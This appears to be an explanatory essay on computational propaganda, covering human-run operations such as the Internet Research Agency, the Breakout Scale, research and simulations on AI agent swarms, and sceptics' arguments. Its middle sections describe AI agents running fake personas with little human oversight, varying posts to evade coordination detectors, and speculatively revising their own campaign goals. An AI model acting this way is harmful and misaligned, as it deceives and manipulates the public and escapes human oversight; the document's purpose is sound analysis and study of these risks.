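# Computational propaganda and the part AI could play in scaling it

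## What computational propaganda is and how it worked before generative AI

Computational propaganda is the use of automation and algorithms to spread misleading political messages over digital networks. It spreads mostly on social media, where software can post and repost faster than any person and the platforms' ranking algorithms determine what users see. Governments, political parties and hired firms practised it for years before generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request). Any claim about what AI changes has to take into account that people did most of the work in those years.

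The term "computational propaganda" comes from academic research on political bots, which began in autumn 2013 at the University of Washington, according to Woolley's *The evolution of computational propaganda* (2020). During the Arab Spring, groups such as the Syrian Electronic Army had used automated Twitter and Facebook profiles to make embattled regimes look popular and to suppress the opposition's communication. The European Research Council later funded a project at the Oxford Internet Institute called Computational Propaganda (COMPROP). In an article connected with that project, *Political Communication, Computational Propaganda, and Autonomous Agents*, Woolley and Howard (2016) defined the subject as an "assemblage of social media platforms, autonomous agents, and big data" tasked with manipulating public opinion. In their *Introduction* (2018) to a book on the subject, published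 before today's chatbots, they warned that machine learning and AI were making the practice harder to track.

Computational propaganda overlaps with several related terms. An *influence operation* is an organised attempt to shift opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it or what they want. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) uses covert activity as the test, so an operation can rely on true material, as when Russian military intelligence leaked genuine emails from the US Democratic Party in 2016. *Disinformation* is false content spread knowingly, while *misinformation* is false content whatever the intent. A *social bot* is a social media account that software runs, wholly or partly, to imitate a person's account. Political campaigns have used them to inflate follower counts, attack opponents and drown out activists' conversations.

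*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, a term known from Facebook's announcements of account removals, means using several accounts together, while hiding who runs them, to make a message look more popular than it is. It does not require bots or false claims, so fifty clerks posting patriotic slogans under invented names would qualify.

In practice, researchers have used "computational propaganda" more loosely than its definition suggests. In *Industrialized Disinformation*, a survey of 81 countries for the Oxford project, Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard (2021) found human-run accounts in 79 countries and automated accounts in only 57.

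### How an operation works

An operation has six stages. Its organisers choose an audience, make content, build accounts and distribute the content through them. Real people or news media then have to pick up the message, and finally somebody has to change a belief or act differently because of it. Analysts have more detailed frameworks, such as ABCDE and DISARM, which *Impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) lists, but these six stages are enough to show where software helped before 2022.

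Automation helped most with distribution. A network of bots can repeat a message thousands of times within minutes, and a platform's trending algorithm may misclassify the burst as public interest. But the method was crude and often easy to trace. In Honduras, public institutions, including the national television station, set up bots to disrupt public debate, and investigators traced all of them to a single range of internet addresses.

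Software also helped propagandists choose their audiences. Bradshaw and colleagues found operators in thirty countries using data to aim deceptive political advertising at particular groups. Estraterra, a Canadian firm that worked for political consultants in Ecuador, spent about $1.38 million on Facebook advertisements there and elsewhere in Latin America. By 2020, according to Woolley, American campaigners were combining voter rolls and credit data with location records from people's phones, which could show who attended which church and how often. Humans still decided which of these people to approach and with what message.

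Accounts that only had to repost took few resources to build. Some operators used an early form of image-generating AI to make profile pictures of people who did not exist. An account that held conversations needed a person to operate it, so doubling the number of these accounts took roughly twice as many people. Leaked documents from Venezuela described government teams organised like military units, in which one person or crew could manage 23 accounts and a "brigade" of 500 could run 11,500.

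People also made the content. Bradshaw and colleagues found disinformation or doctored media in 76 countries but few political deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio made with AI). Ordinary editing was usually enough, as in a manipulated video that made Argentina's security minister, Patricia Bullrich, appear drunk before the country's 2019 election.

Getting real people to pick up a message was harder to automate. Woolley and his team interviewed more than eighty data brokers, consultants and party technologists, most of them American. The interviewees still found bots useful for fooling trending algorithms, but to change minds they preferred volunteers and paid supporters working inside small groups on services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. They also paid "nano-influencers" with fewer than 10,000 followers to pass messages to people who knew them. The interviewees were judging their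 own trade, and some had services to sell, so their opinions are better evidence that some money was moving from bots to people by 2020 than that the methods worked, for which they are weak evidence.

### Who ran the operations

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, is the best-known operator of the period. The following details are allegations from the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*. The company had hundreds of employees and departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. In April 2014 it formed a unit focused on the American public, sometimes called the "translator project", which had more than eighty staff by July 2016. Companies controlled by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin funded the work. By September 2016 the monthly budget exceeded 73 million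 roubles (over $1.25 million), but this covered a wider programme that also targeted Russians and audiences in other countries.

Much of the work resembled an office job. Employees known as "specialists" wrote in day and night shifts to match American time zones, and the agency circulated lists of US holidays to give the accounts something plausible to post. Staff tracked the size of American political groups on social media, how often they posted and how many comments they drew. Two employees toured nine states in June 2014 to gather intelligence. Two years later, a Texas activist advised employees posing as Americans to focus on "purple states", which either party might win, and they began using the phrase when directing their own efforts. Employees ran pages on divisive subjects such as immigration, bought advertisements in the names of Americans and paid real Americans to promote or disparage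 candidates. These activities alone don't show whether the operation changed any votes.

The Chinese government's commenters, by contrast, wrote to distract readers. They were known as the "50c party", after a rumour that the state paid them 50 Chinese cents a post, and most journalists and scholars assumed that they argued with the regime's critics. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, tested this assumption using emails that an anonymous blogger had released from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. They extracted 43,757 posts from 2,341 emails. More than 200 government bodies, including the commerce and tax bureaus, had contributed 99.3 per cent of the posts. Nearly all the writers were government employees, and the researchers found no sign of piecework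 pay or bots.

In a random sample of 200 of the commenters' posts, King and colleagues found none that taunted foreign countries or argued with critics. They classed about 80 per cent of the whole archive as cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and praise for revolutionary martyrs. The posts came in bursts, with more than 18,000 around Tomb Sweeping Day, a festival with a history of protest, and 1,100 immediately after riots in Xinjiang. The researchers inferred that the government wanted to draw attention away from anything that might bring crowds onto the streets. They could not observe that intention directly, but the timing of the posts and the office's instructions to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events" are consistent with it.

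To see whether Zhanggong was typical, researchers identified likely government commenters elsewhere in China and sent them a disguised survey question. Among those who replied, 59 per cent acknowledged posting for the government, close to the 57 per cent among known commenters from the leak and far above the 19 per cent among other users. Only 6.5 per cent replied, but the comparison still supports the claim that the practice was national.

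Their most famous number, an estimate of 448 million fabricated posts a year, is less reliable. It comes from scaling up an estimated 154,216 posts in Zhanggong by the number of internet users, first to Jiangxi province and then to China. The two steps use different figures for Jiangxi's internet users, about 20 million in the first and 14.68 million in the second. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly to China's 618 million users would give roughly 328 million posts. By either estimate, this was a vast operation that relied on human writers.

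Governments and parties without such a workforce could hire one. The Oxford project found organised manipulation by governments or parties in 28 countries in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 70 in 2019, according to a summary of its 2019 edition reposted by Stephen's Lighthouse in *Free Oxford University report* (2026). The total reached 81 in the 2020 edition. The number of countries where private firms ran campaigns for a political client grew faster, from 9 in 2017 to 21 in 2018, 25 in 2019 and 48 in 2020. Bradshaw and colleagues counted more than 65 such firms since 2018 and almost $60 million in contracts since 2009. One of them, Israel's Archimedes Group, ran campaigns across Africa, Latin America and South East Asia. These firms typically created fake personas, picked audiences for targeted messages and used bots or other means to push topics into trending lists.

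These totals cover only known activity. The researchers searched news reports and earlier studies, wrote up each country and asked experts to check the result, so a rising count reflects more reporting as well as more activity. Each country also counts once, whatever the size of its effort. The 2020 list includes both China, which had large permanent teams, and Sweden, which was grouped with countries whose small teams typically worked around elections and then stopped.

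### The Breakout Scale

Counting countries, accounts or posts does not show whether anyone outside an operation paid attention, and audience totals are not much better. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen the Internet Research Agency's content, but Nimmo, who then led investigations at the social media analytics company Graphika, considered this a poor measure of impact. The figure left out every other platform and did not show how often each person had seen the material or how much of the activity came from fake accounts.

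His alternative relies on the fact that a message cannot change a community it never reaches, and that outsiders can track how it passes from one community to the next. The insertion point is where operators plant a message. A breakout happens when real users, journalists or public figures carry the message from there to a new audience. The scale has six levels, and all the examples below are Nimmo's.

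| Level | How far the operation spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond the first community | A Polish network produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes in 2017; activity fell to zero within a couple of hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout | The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon ran hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts reacted |
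| Three | Several communities on several platforms, but not the mainstream media | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory spread from fringe forums to a range of platforms before the press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media | The *Los Angeles Times* embedded two of the Internet Research Agency's tweets in a 2017 article about Starbucks and refugees |
| Five | Celebrities or leading politicians | The musician Roger Waters repeated the false claim, which the Kremlin and the Syrian regime had spread, that the White Helmets rescue group was fake |
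| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Leaks from Russia's hack of the Democratic National Committee in 2016 led its chairwoman to resign |

A level describes an operation at one moment. The Internet Research Agency had little organic reach in September 2014 and reached Level Six in 2016. By October 2019 it was back to limited breakout on a single platform, Instagram. Operations seldom stay at Level Three, because a story that spreads that widely tends to attract reporters, and their coverage moves it up to Level Four.

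The scale measures potential impact, so a high level does not prove that an operation had an effect. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies on the same day in Houston, Texas, and encouraged protesters on one side to bring firearms, which put the operation at Level Six. Fewer than a dozen people came on that side, an estimated sixty turned out against them, and nobody was hurt. The scale can also understate the effect of operations that do not need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* finds it suitable for campaigns that seek virality but limited for others. China's commenters are arguably an example of the latter, since a flood of cheerful posts can change the subject on a local forum without spreading beyond it.

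### Four views of what AI changes

Before 2022, software was most useful for distributing propaganda, while people did most of the writing and kept up the personas. Generative AI can take over much of that work, and there are four main views of what follows. One is that it makes propaganda a new kind of threat, because an operation no longer needs a large staff to write and converse at scale. Sceptics think this fear is overstated, because content was never scarce and it is as hard as before to win attention and change minds. Others expect the main damage to be to trust and shared sources of information, even if few of the fakes persuade anyone. The most speculative view is that an AI system could run propaganda campaigns in pursuit of its own goal, with no human operator.

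## The view that AI makes propaganda a new kind of threat

Before generative AI, anyone running an influence operation had to trade off size against plausibility, because only people could hold a conversation and bots could be deployed in far greater numbers. Those who see a new kind of threat believe that AI agents remove this trade-off. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out a task over many steps. A group of agents could in principle be as large as a botnet and converse like human staff.

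*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026, makes the fullest case for this view. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the journalist Maria Ressa and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. The paper begins with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think the campaign shows the limits of human labour, since staff are expensive, post at a human pace and can test only a few versions of a message. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so the lack of a detected effect on opinions or turnout does not mean the campaign failed completely.

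Much of the argument depends on the inference that if labour was the constraint, removing it should change the outcome. But the 2016 result could equally be explained by people being hard to persuade, whoever writes the posts.

### What makes a group of agents a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

- The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
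- They coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses.
- They operate with minimal human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

Older operations had some of these properties. The Internet Research Agency's staff kept up personas for years and adjusted their messages, and botnets needed little supervision once someone had written the script. Proponents of this view consider the combination new. An AI persona could refer back in March to an argument it had with someone in January, while thousands of others did the same without a person reading any of the conversations.

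They list five advances that make this possible. Agents can coordinate among themselves and synchronise only occasionally with a central node, so one operator could run thousands of personas. They can use systems that map a social network and identify its key communities. Their posts, photographs and irregular posting times can pass for a person's. They may come to test many versions of a message and spread whichever does best. They can also stay active around the clock for months or years. These advances are not equally well established. In their account, message testing is something that may develop. Constant activity follows from low running costs more than from any technical breakthrough.

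### How a swarm could do harm

Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as "conditional claims". They expect harm mainly where platforms reward engagement and coordinated messaging without checking where the messaging comes from, and they think most large platforms do this today.

The first harm is false consensus. People judge what is normal or reasonable partly by what others around them seem to think. Agreement among a hundred strangers who formed their opinions separately is some evidence that they are right, but a reader can't distinguish it from agreement among a hundred accounts run by one operator, which is no evidence at all. A swarm could post the same claim in communities that otherwise disagree, argue for it in each community's style, and use other personas to like the posts. The claim would appear to have support across the political divide, and real users might repeat it.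 This could also damage the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's combined judgements to beat an expert's, which works only when people judge independently. Simple botnets already fake agreement, so the difference is one of degree, although a large one if the personas can answer questions and defend their opinions.

A lasting presence would work more slowly. An account that has spent a year discussing football or childcare has a reputation in its group by the time it raises politics. AI agents could run such accounts far more cheaply than human operators, and the authors think these agents could gradually shift a community's vocabulary, its symbols and eventually its sense of who belongs. The authors give a plausible mechanism for this but no measured case.

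A swarm of agents could also tailor its account of an event to each community's grievances and cultural references. The fear is that groups would end up with separate versions of reality and find compromise harder. Whether tailored messages persuade people better than generic ones, and how well models can tailor them, are empirical questions. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on Africa, that a model may write grammatical sentences in a language without knowing the history or politics that would make them convincing. Models perform much worse in many African languages than in English. This limits propagandists, but it also weakens the automated moderation and fact-checking meant to stop them.

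The last main mechanism is evading detection. Investigators usually find coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence, such as identical text or simultaneous posts. Agents that write every post afresh and keep different hours would remove much of that evidence. A member of the swarm paper's team described a forerunner in Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026). In mid-2023 he and his colleagues found "fox8", a network of more than a thousand Twitter bots that promoted cryptocurrency scams with text from ChatGPT. The bots held realistic discussions with each other and with people, which led the platform's algorithm to show their posts more widely. Neither the team's bot detector nor models trained to recognise AI-written text could identify them. The researchers found them only because careless operators had let through posts in which ChatGPT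 refused a request and identified itself as an AI language model. The case is good evidence that detectors of the time could fail, but it does not show how many better-run networks escaped notice, although the researchers believe that there were others.

Some of the harms do not require anyone to change their mind. Thousands of personas could harass a journalist or politician and adapt their abuse to the target's replies. The target might leave public life before a platform's staff could distinguish the attack from genuine criticism. This threat of harassment is arguably the strongest part of the case, because it requires only a large volume of varied messages. The claim that swarms could open the way to emergency rule is much weaker. It holds only if swarms spread doubt about courts or electoral commissions, the public loses confidence as a result, and a government then postpones an election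 or rejects its result with public consent.

### Degrees of autonomy

In the Africa paper, Schroeder and colleagues define "swarm" narrowly so that it doesn't become a name for any propaganda that involves AI. To count as a swarm, a system needs several agents that coordinate, keep an identity or role over time, adapt to what happens and divide the work among themselves. A large volume of AI-written political content is not a swarm, and neither is a set of fake accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule. People who use a chatbot to help manage several accounts are running an AI-assisted operation rather than a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues treat each criterion as a matter of degree and arrange operations on four levels.

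| Level | What the AI does | Who directs the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content production | Writes, translates, summarises or varies messages | People |
| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Helps maintain distinct personas that post aligned content | Mostly people |
| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaigning | Responds to engagement, changes messages or targets and coordinates accounts | Agents, with reduced human supervision |
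| 4. Goal-revising swarms | Also changes intermediate objectives, reassigns tasks and sustains the campaign through feedback | Agents |

An intermediate objective is a step toward the campaign's final aim. Suppose an operator tells a system to build support for a new law. At the third level, the agents might find that jokes spread better than arguments and write more jokes. At the fourth, they might stop promoting the law and set out to discredit its main opponent. The paper calls the fourth level speculative, and a system can qualify as a swarm without reaching it.

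Their definition is looser than the one in *Science*. It requires only "partially persistent" identities, or a lasting role in their place, and "some degree of operational autonomy". The system no longer has to work across platforms. This suits researchers who want to measure real cases, but it also makes it easier to claim that a swarm exists.

Some proponents of this view expect "cyborg" propaganda, which combines AI and human work, to come first. Models draft messages and test emotional angles, while people provide judgement, local knowledge and accounts that others already trust. Ethiopia's government, for example, already works through officials, paid influencers and supporters abroad. AI could help such a network address Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and English speakers separately, but the network would still need people who know what each audience finds credible.

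### What simulations have found

It would be unethical to release a political swarm on the public as an experiment, so researchers have built artificial social networks and filled them with language-model agents. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Web Conference, examined whether agents would coordinate without a person directing them. The network had 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election, and half of these users leaned toward the campaign's side.

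The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the operators knew only their common goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared strategy. Each condition had three runs of 50 rounds.

| Measure | Common goal only | Teammates known | Group strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
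| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Similarity of operators' posts (ordinary users: 0.61–0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Share of original posts containing the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Operators that were told who their teammates were coordinated almost as closely as those that planned together. Orlando and colleagues conclude that coordination may not need a central command, which matters to investigators who hope to trace one. According to the main text, the operators received no coordination guidelines, but according to an appendix, the prompt that named their teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". The researchers may therefore have asked for some of the behaviour they call emergent.

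More than 80 per cent of the ordinary users on the campaign's side adopted the hashtag after seeing no more than ten operator posts, while opponents took longer. Using a hashtag does not mean agreeing with it. But comments per post stayed at about 0.33 in all conditions, and the audience did not become more diverse.

The similarity scores are evidence against the claim that swarms will avoid the repetition that exposes botnets. The scores compare meaning, so posts with different wording can still score high, and the operators' posts were far more alike than those of ordinary users. Planning together made them slightly more alike, and several agents recommended shared key phrases. A common hashtag and candidate would make any group's posts more similar, and nobody told these agents to hide. Still, the ability to produce varied content was not enough to make the agents do so, and an investigator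 who compared meanings and re-sharing patterns would have found plenty of evidence of coordination.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated much larger campaigns. Some of the researchers also worked on the *Science* article or the Africa paper, so this is not an independent check on the swarm argument. The main runs had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operators, and a "manager" agent privately guided the operators. The campaign passed through ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the results. Each run had a matching baseline with the same civilians and platform but no operators or manager, and the researchers repeated each pair 13 times.

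Every civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for each attitude under study. When a civilian encountered a relevant post, a language model acting as judge rated it, and a fixed rule calculated the change in the score:

*change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weighting × repetition × the topic's rate of change × direction × the judge's confidence*

Direction determines whether the post raises or lowers the score, and the repetition term can reduce the effect of each further encounter with the same post. A campaign's result is its "directional lift", the average change with the campaign minus the average change in the baseline, counted as positive when the difference is in the campaign's intended direction.

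In one set of runs, operators tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the lifts were 0.130 and 0.132. In another set, they tried to reduce trust in public institutions, and the lift was 0.336. All three results were statistically significant but small, at between 1 and 4 per cent of the scale, even with one operator for every ten civilians. In the runs about institutions, civilians' views also moved further apart, and by the end about 43 per cent of their measured posts touched on the subject. The researchers did not measure how often civilians raised it without a campaign, so it is unclear how much of that discussion the operators caused.

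A further run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the software could work at that size. The evidence about changed attitudes comes from the smaller runs.

Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world. They wrote the rule for changing attitudes into the program as an assumption. Statistical significance here means that the program gives consistent results when repeated, and more repetitions could not show that people follow the rule. The reported runs also used a single model, Gemma 4 31B. Language models both write the posts and rate how persuasive they are, and those ratings may differ from people's.

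These two simulations show that agents can carry a campaign through many rounds without a person choosing each action, and that small changes in the information they have affect how they coordinate. The simulations also produce complete records of artificial campaigns, which researchers can use to test detectors. They cannot show whether real people would notice the posts among everything else they see, or still hold a changed opinion a month later.

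IO Factory compares an AI campaign with no campaign, and Orlando and colleagues compare AI agents with other AI agents. Neither compares agents with a scripted botnet or a team of human operators, the comparison that matters most to this view, so neither can show that agents do better than the older methods. In the Africa paper, Schroeder and colleagues propose simulations that would compare centrally controlled accounts, adaptive agents and mixed teams of people and AI.

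### Has anyone run a full swarm?

An obvious objection is that nobody has publicly documented a large-scale swarm. The University of British Columbia, where one of the paper's authors works, acknowledged in a press release in early 2026 that such swarms were not yet fully realised. SciTechDaily republished the release as *The AI Threat You’ll Never See Coming Is Already Talking to You* (2026).

The objection became harder to maintain in September. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), in the *New York Times*, reported that agents built on Chinese open-source models had handled every stage of several campaigns, from opening fake accounts to coordinating their messages. Its sources, mostly unnamed US officials and security researchers, attributed campaigns to the Iranian and Chinese states and to two private companies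 in Israel. A shorter version in *The Indian Express*, *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, reports that nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans.

More is known about one of the Israeli cases because the company behind it, IntelEye, has discussed it. According to ynet's *צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב*, a Hebrew account of the same investigation, the firm bought about 10,000 social media accounts and its agents used about 1,000 of them. A co-founder said the model chose the topics and wrote the texts without direct human involvement. He called the project defensive research and denied that the company runs influence campaigns. Meta described the project as an apparent attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms and said its automated systems had removed most of them.

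These cases seem to have three of the five properties in the *Science* definition: coordination, little human oversight and activity on several platforms. The published accounts do not establish that the agents remembered earlier conversations or changed tactics in response to people's reactions. Frenkel and colleagues also called the campaigns crude. Nobody has yet publicly documented a full swarm, but agents may now have run a campaign largely by themselves. If the officials are right, the cases belong somewhere between the second and third levels of the Africa paper's scale.

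Schroeder and colleagues' reply has never depended on a documented case of an AI swarm. In October 2026, after the *New York Times* report, they still found "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They argue that the components already exist and are becoming cheaper, that hybrid operations are the more immediate danger, and that governments should act before the technology matures. Small models on ordinary hardware can already write short political messages in the voice of a chosen persona, although Schroeder and colleagues accept that this does not establish what a whole campaign would cost.

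Another reply is that a good swarm would be hard to detect. Its accounts would look ordinary one by one, and the researcher writing in Salon says that academics have lost the platform data they would need to find the pattern. This is a fair reason not to take much comfort from the lack of known cases, but it is not evidence that hidden swarms exist. If the lack of cases counted as support for the theory, nothing could disprove it. The Africa paper avoids this problem by proposing signs that investigators could look for, such as accounts that exchange tasks after a platform removes some of them or that change their framing together when a correction appears.

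Finding those signs would show that swarms exist, but not that they work. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, published on 5 October 2026, DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

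## The view that the fear is overstated

Sceptics accept that generative AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce but doubt that this will change much. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) examined three common fears: that AI would make false content more plentiful, more convincing and tailored to each reader. It concluded that existing research pointed to modest effects at best. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay restated the case in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay also covered several newer fears and limited the argument to broadly democratic countries.

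### More content

AI models can write false articles and posts at almost no cost, so propagandists could in theory flood the internet and drown out accurate reporting. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that a larger supply would lead people to consume more false content only if it was scarce before, or if they wanted more than they could find. They think neither is true. Posting a false claim was already nearly free, and huge numbers of such posts go unnoticed. People who want to read that an election was rigged can already find articles and posts claiming it. Attention is also limited, so each new post competes with everything else a person could read or watch, most of which has nothing to do with politics.

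On this account, demand determines how much false content people consume. The people who consume a lot of it tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they seek it out. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country but are more popular in more corrupt ones, a difference that availability alone can't explain.

Simon and Altay allow for one partial exception. AI-generated content has less competition in a data void (a topic with so little reliable material that whoever publishes first shapes what searches and chatbots return), so it could have a stronger effect there. They still see no reason why it would do better there than false content that people write.

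The demand argument is strongest for propaganda that people have to seek out. It is weaker for the AI personas that worry Schroeder and colleagues, because these personas join groups whose members can then come across propaganda without wanting it.

### How much false content people see

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), a review in *Nature*, collects the main measurements of people's exposure to false and extreme content. Most of the studies it covers counted visits or links to websites that fact-checkers or rating services considered untrustworthy.

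| What researchers measured | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy sites' share of visits to news sites | US, around the 2016 election | 5.9% |
| Untrustworthy sites' share of all web traffic | US, UK, France and Germany, 2017–2021 | 0.1–4.4% |
| Untrustworthy sources' share of political links seen on Twitter | US, 2016 campaign | 6.7% |
| Far-left and far-right sources' share of YouTube watch time | 2016–2019 | Under 0.5% |
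| Fake news sites' share of the whole media diet, including television | US | 0.1% |

The results depend on what each study used as the total. The last figure is so low partly because its total includes television as well as the internet. Large absolute numbers, on the other hand, can make exposure seem greater than it was. The Internet Research Agency's posts, which may have reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook, made up about 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Americans estimate that 65 per cent of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

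A typical person sees even less than these averages suggest, because a small minority accounts for most of the exposure. Around the 2016 election, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious websites. Between 2016 and 2019, fewer than 1 per cent of Americans consumed 85 per cent of vaccine-sceptical content.

Much of this minority seems to have held extreme opinions already. Americans who watched extremist YouTube channels were more likely to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment beforehand, and many subscribed to the channels or followed links from fringe sites. Only 0.4 per cent of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels. When the far-right social network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because Parler's users moved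 to similar sites.

Serious harm is possible even when average exposure is low. Someone who already agrees with a message can still be moved to act on it, and an operation trying to bring armed men to a rally does not need to reach the average voter. Budak and colleagues accept this, and think the risk of real-world harm is greatest among the heaviest consumers. They cite research linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest, and want platforms to measure exposure in extremist groups as well as among typical users. Their figures are good evidence against claims of mass persuasion, but not against claims about incitement or harassment.

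The measurements also have gaps. Counting whole websites overstates exposure, since untrustworthy sites also publish true articles, but it leaves out sites that nobody has listed and false stories in reputable outlets. Most of the studies had no data on what people saw inside social media platforms, especially in mobile apps. The figures in the table all predate ChatGPT, and none would include a thousand AI personas agreeing with one another in a comment section without linking to a dubious site.

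Another weakness is that nearly all the data come from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect exposure to be higher elsewhere, partly because platforms make less effort there. Facebook spent 3.2 million hours in 2020 on finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, but only 13 per cent of that time went to countries outside the US. By 2021 it offered its services in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in only 70. *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024) adds that platforms have been sharing less data with researchers, particularly in the Global South, which may delay better evidence.

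Simon and Altay reasonably warn against assuming that people in poorer countries are more gullible, but gullibility is not the main issue. In the 2023 paper, the sceptics credited journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals with keeping misinformation rare in rich democracies. If they are right, their findings offer little reassurance about countries where those professions are weak or the government controls them.

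### Better content

The second fear is that AI will make falsehoods more convincing, with fluent prose, scientific-looking references, or video that viewers can't tell from a real recording. Sceptics answer that propagandists could already make their material look better and often don't bother. Photoshop has existed for decades, yet many of them still use a real photograph with a false caption. Crude material is good enough for an audience that mainly wants support for a story it already believes, and a shaky video may even look more authentic than a polished one.

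The 2024 US election provides some support for this view. Simon and Altay report that the News Literacy Project, a media education group, found AI in only about 6 per cent of the examples of election misinformation it tracked. Images and quotations taken out of context were far more common. These figures reflect what propagandists chose to use and what trackers identified, so they would miss any fake good enough to escape notice. They also don't measure how convincing the AI material was.

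Sceptics also think people judge a message largely by its source. In Simon and Altay's example, a poor smartphone video has more impact when the BBC shares it than a high-quality video from an ordinary user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the video but can hardly make its source more trustworthy. This argument is harder to defend for a persona that has spent a year being helpful in a small online group, or for a cloned voice, which gains credibility from the real person it imitates.

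In their 2023 paper, Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that reliable publishers can use AI too, and that people see far more accurate content than false content. Suppose someone reads 95 accurate articles and 5 false ones. If AI makes every accurate article slightly more appealing, each false one would have to improve 19 times as much to cancel out the benefit. Using estimates of how rare false content is, the researchers put the required ratio at between 20 and 100. They knew of no argument that AI would favour misinformation by that much.

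This calculation treats all articles as equally important, but one believable lie about where to vote, published on election morning, could do more harm than twenty accurate articles could undo. Simon and Altay have also become less confident that AI will help newsrooms and producers of misinformation equally. In 2025 they assumed that it would help the producers proportionally more, because newsrooms have reputations to protect and use it cautiously. They did not suggest that the difference was close to twentyfold, and they still expected demand and trust in sources to matter more than quality.

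### More personal content

AI could also write a different message for every voter, based on that person's opinions and worries. Before generative AI, campaigns could aim advertisements at groups, but writing for each individual cost too much. Sceptics mainly reply that a tailored message still has to reach its target. Advertising space costs the same whoever writes the advertisement, and many people ignore political messages or dislike those that seem to use too much personal information.

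They also doubt that tailoring adds much. In experiments by Hackenburg and Margetts, messages written by GPT-4 were persuasive, but those tailored to the recipient were not statistically more persuasive than generic ones. Tappin and colleagues found diminishing returns once campaigns targeted people on more than a few characteristics. Simon and Altay point out that effects are much larger in studies where people rate how persuasive a message seems than in studies that measure whether opinions changed, partly because people give higher ratings to messages they already agree with.

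This view draws on a broader claim that political persuasion is difficult by any method. One large American experiment exposed about 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. Kalla and Broockman's review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Persuasion is especially hard in general elections because most voters already have party loyalties, so the same methods might work better in a referendum on an unfamiliar question.

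Part of the sceptics' argument against personalisation has weakened since 2023, when they wrote that language models held no direct information about their users. In 2025, Simon and Altay acknowledged that ChatGPT and Gemini could remember users' preferences and that models could infer a person's location or occupation from their public posts. They argued, however, that AI companies were unlikely to share such data with campaigns, and that doing so would be illegal in many countries. But an operation that runs its own agents would not need the companies' data if the agents could read its targets' posts.

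The claim that AI does not reduce the cost of delivery may also not hold for agents. An agent can run a persona that tries to build its own following instead of paying for advertising to reach people. The Iranian accounts in the *New York Times* report gained followers, although a follower count does not show how many real people paid attention.

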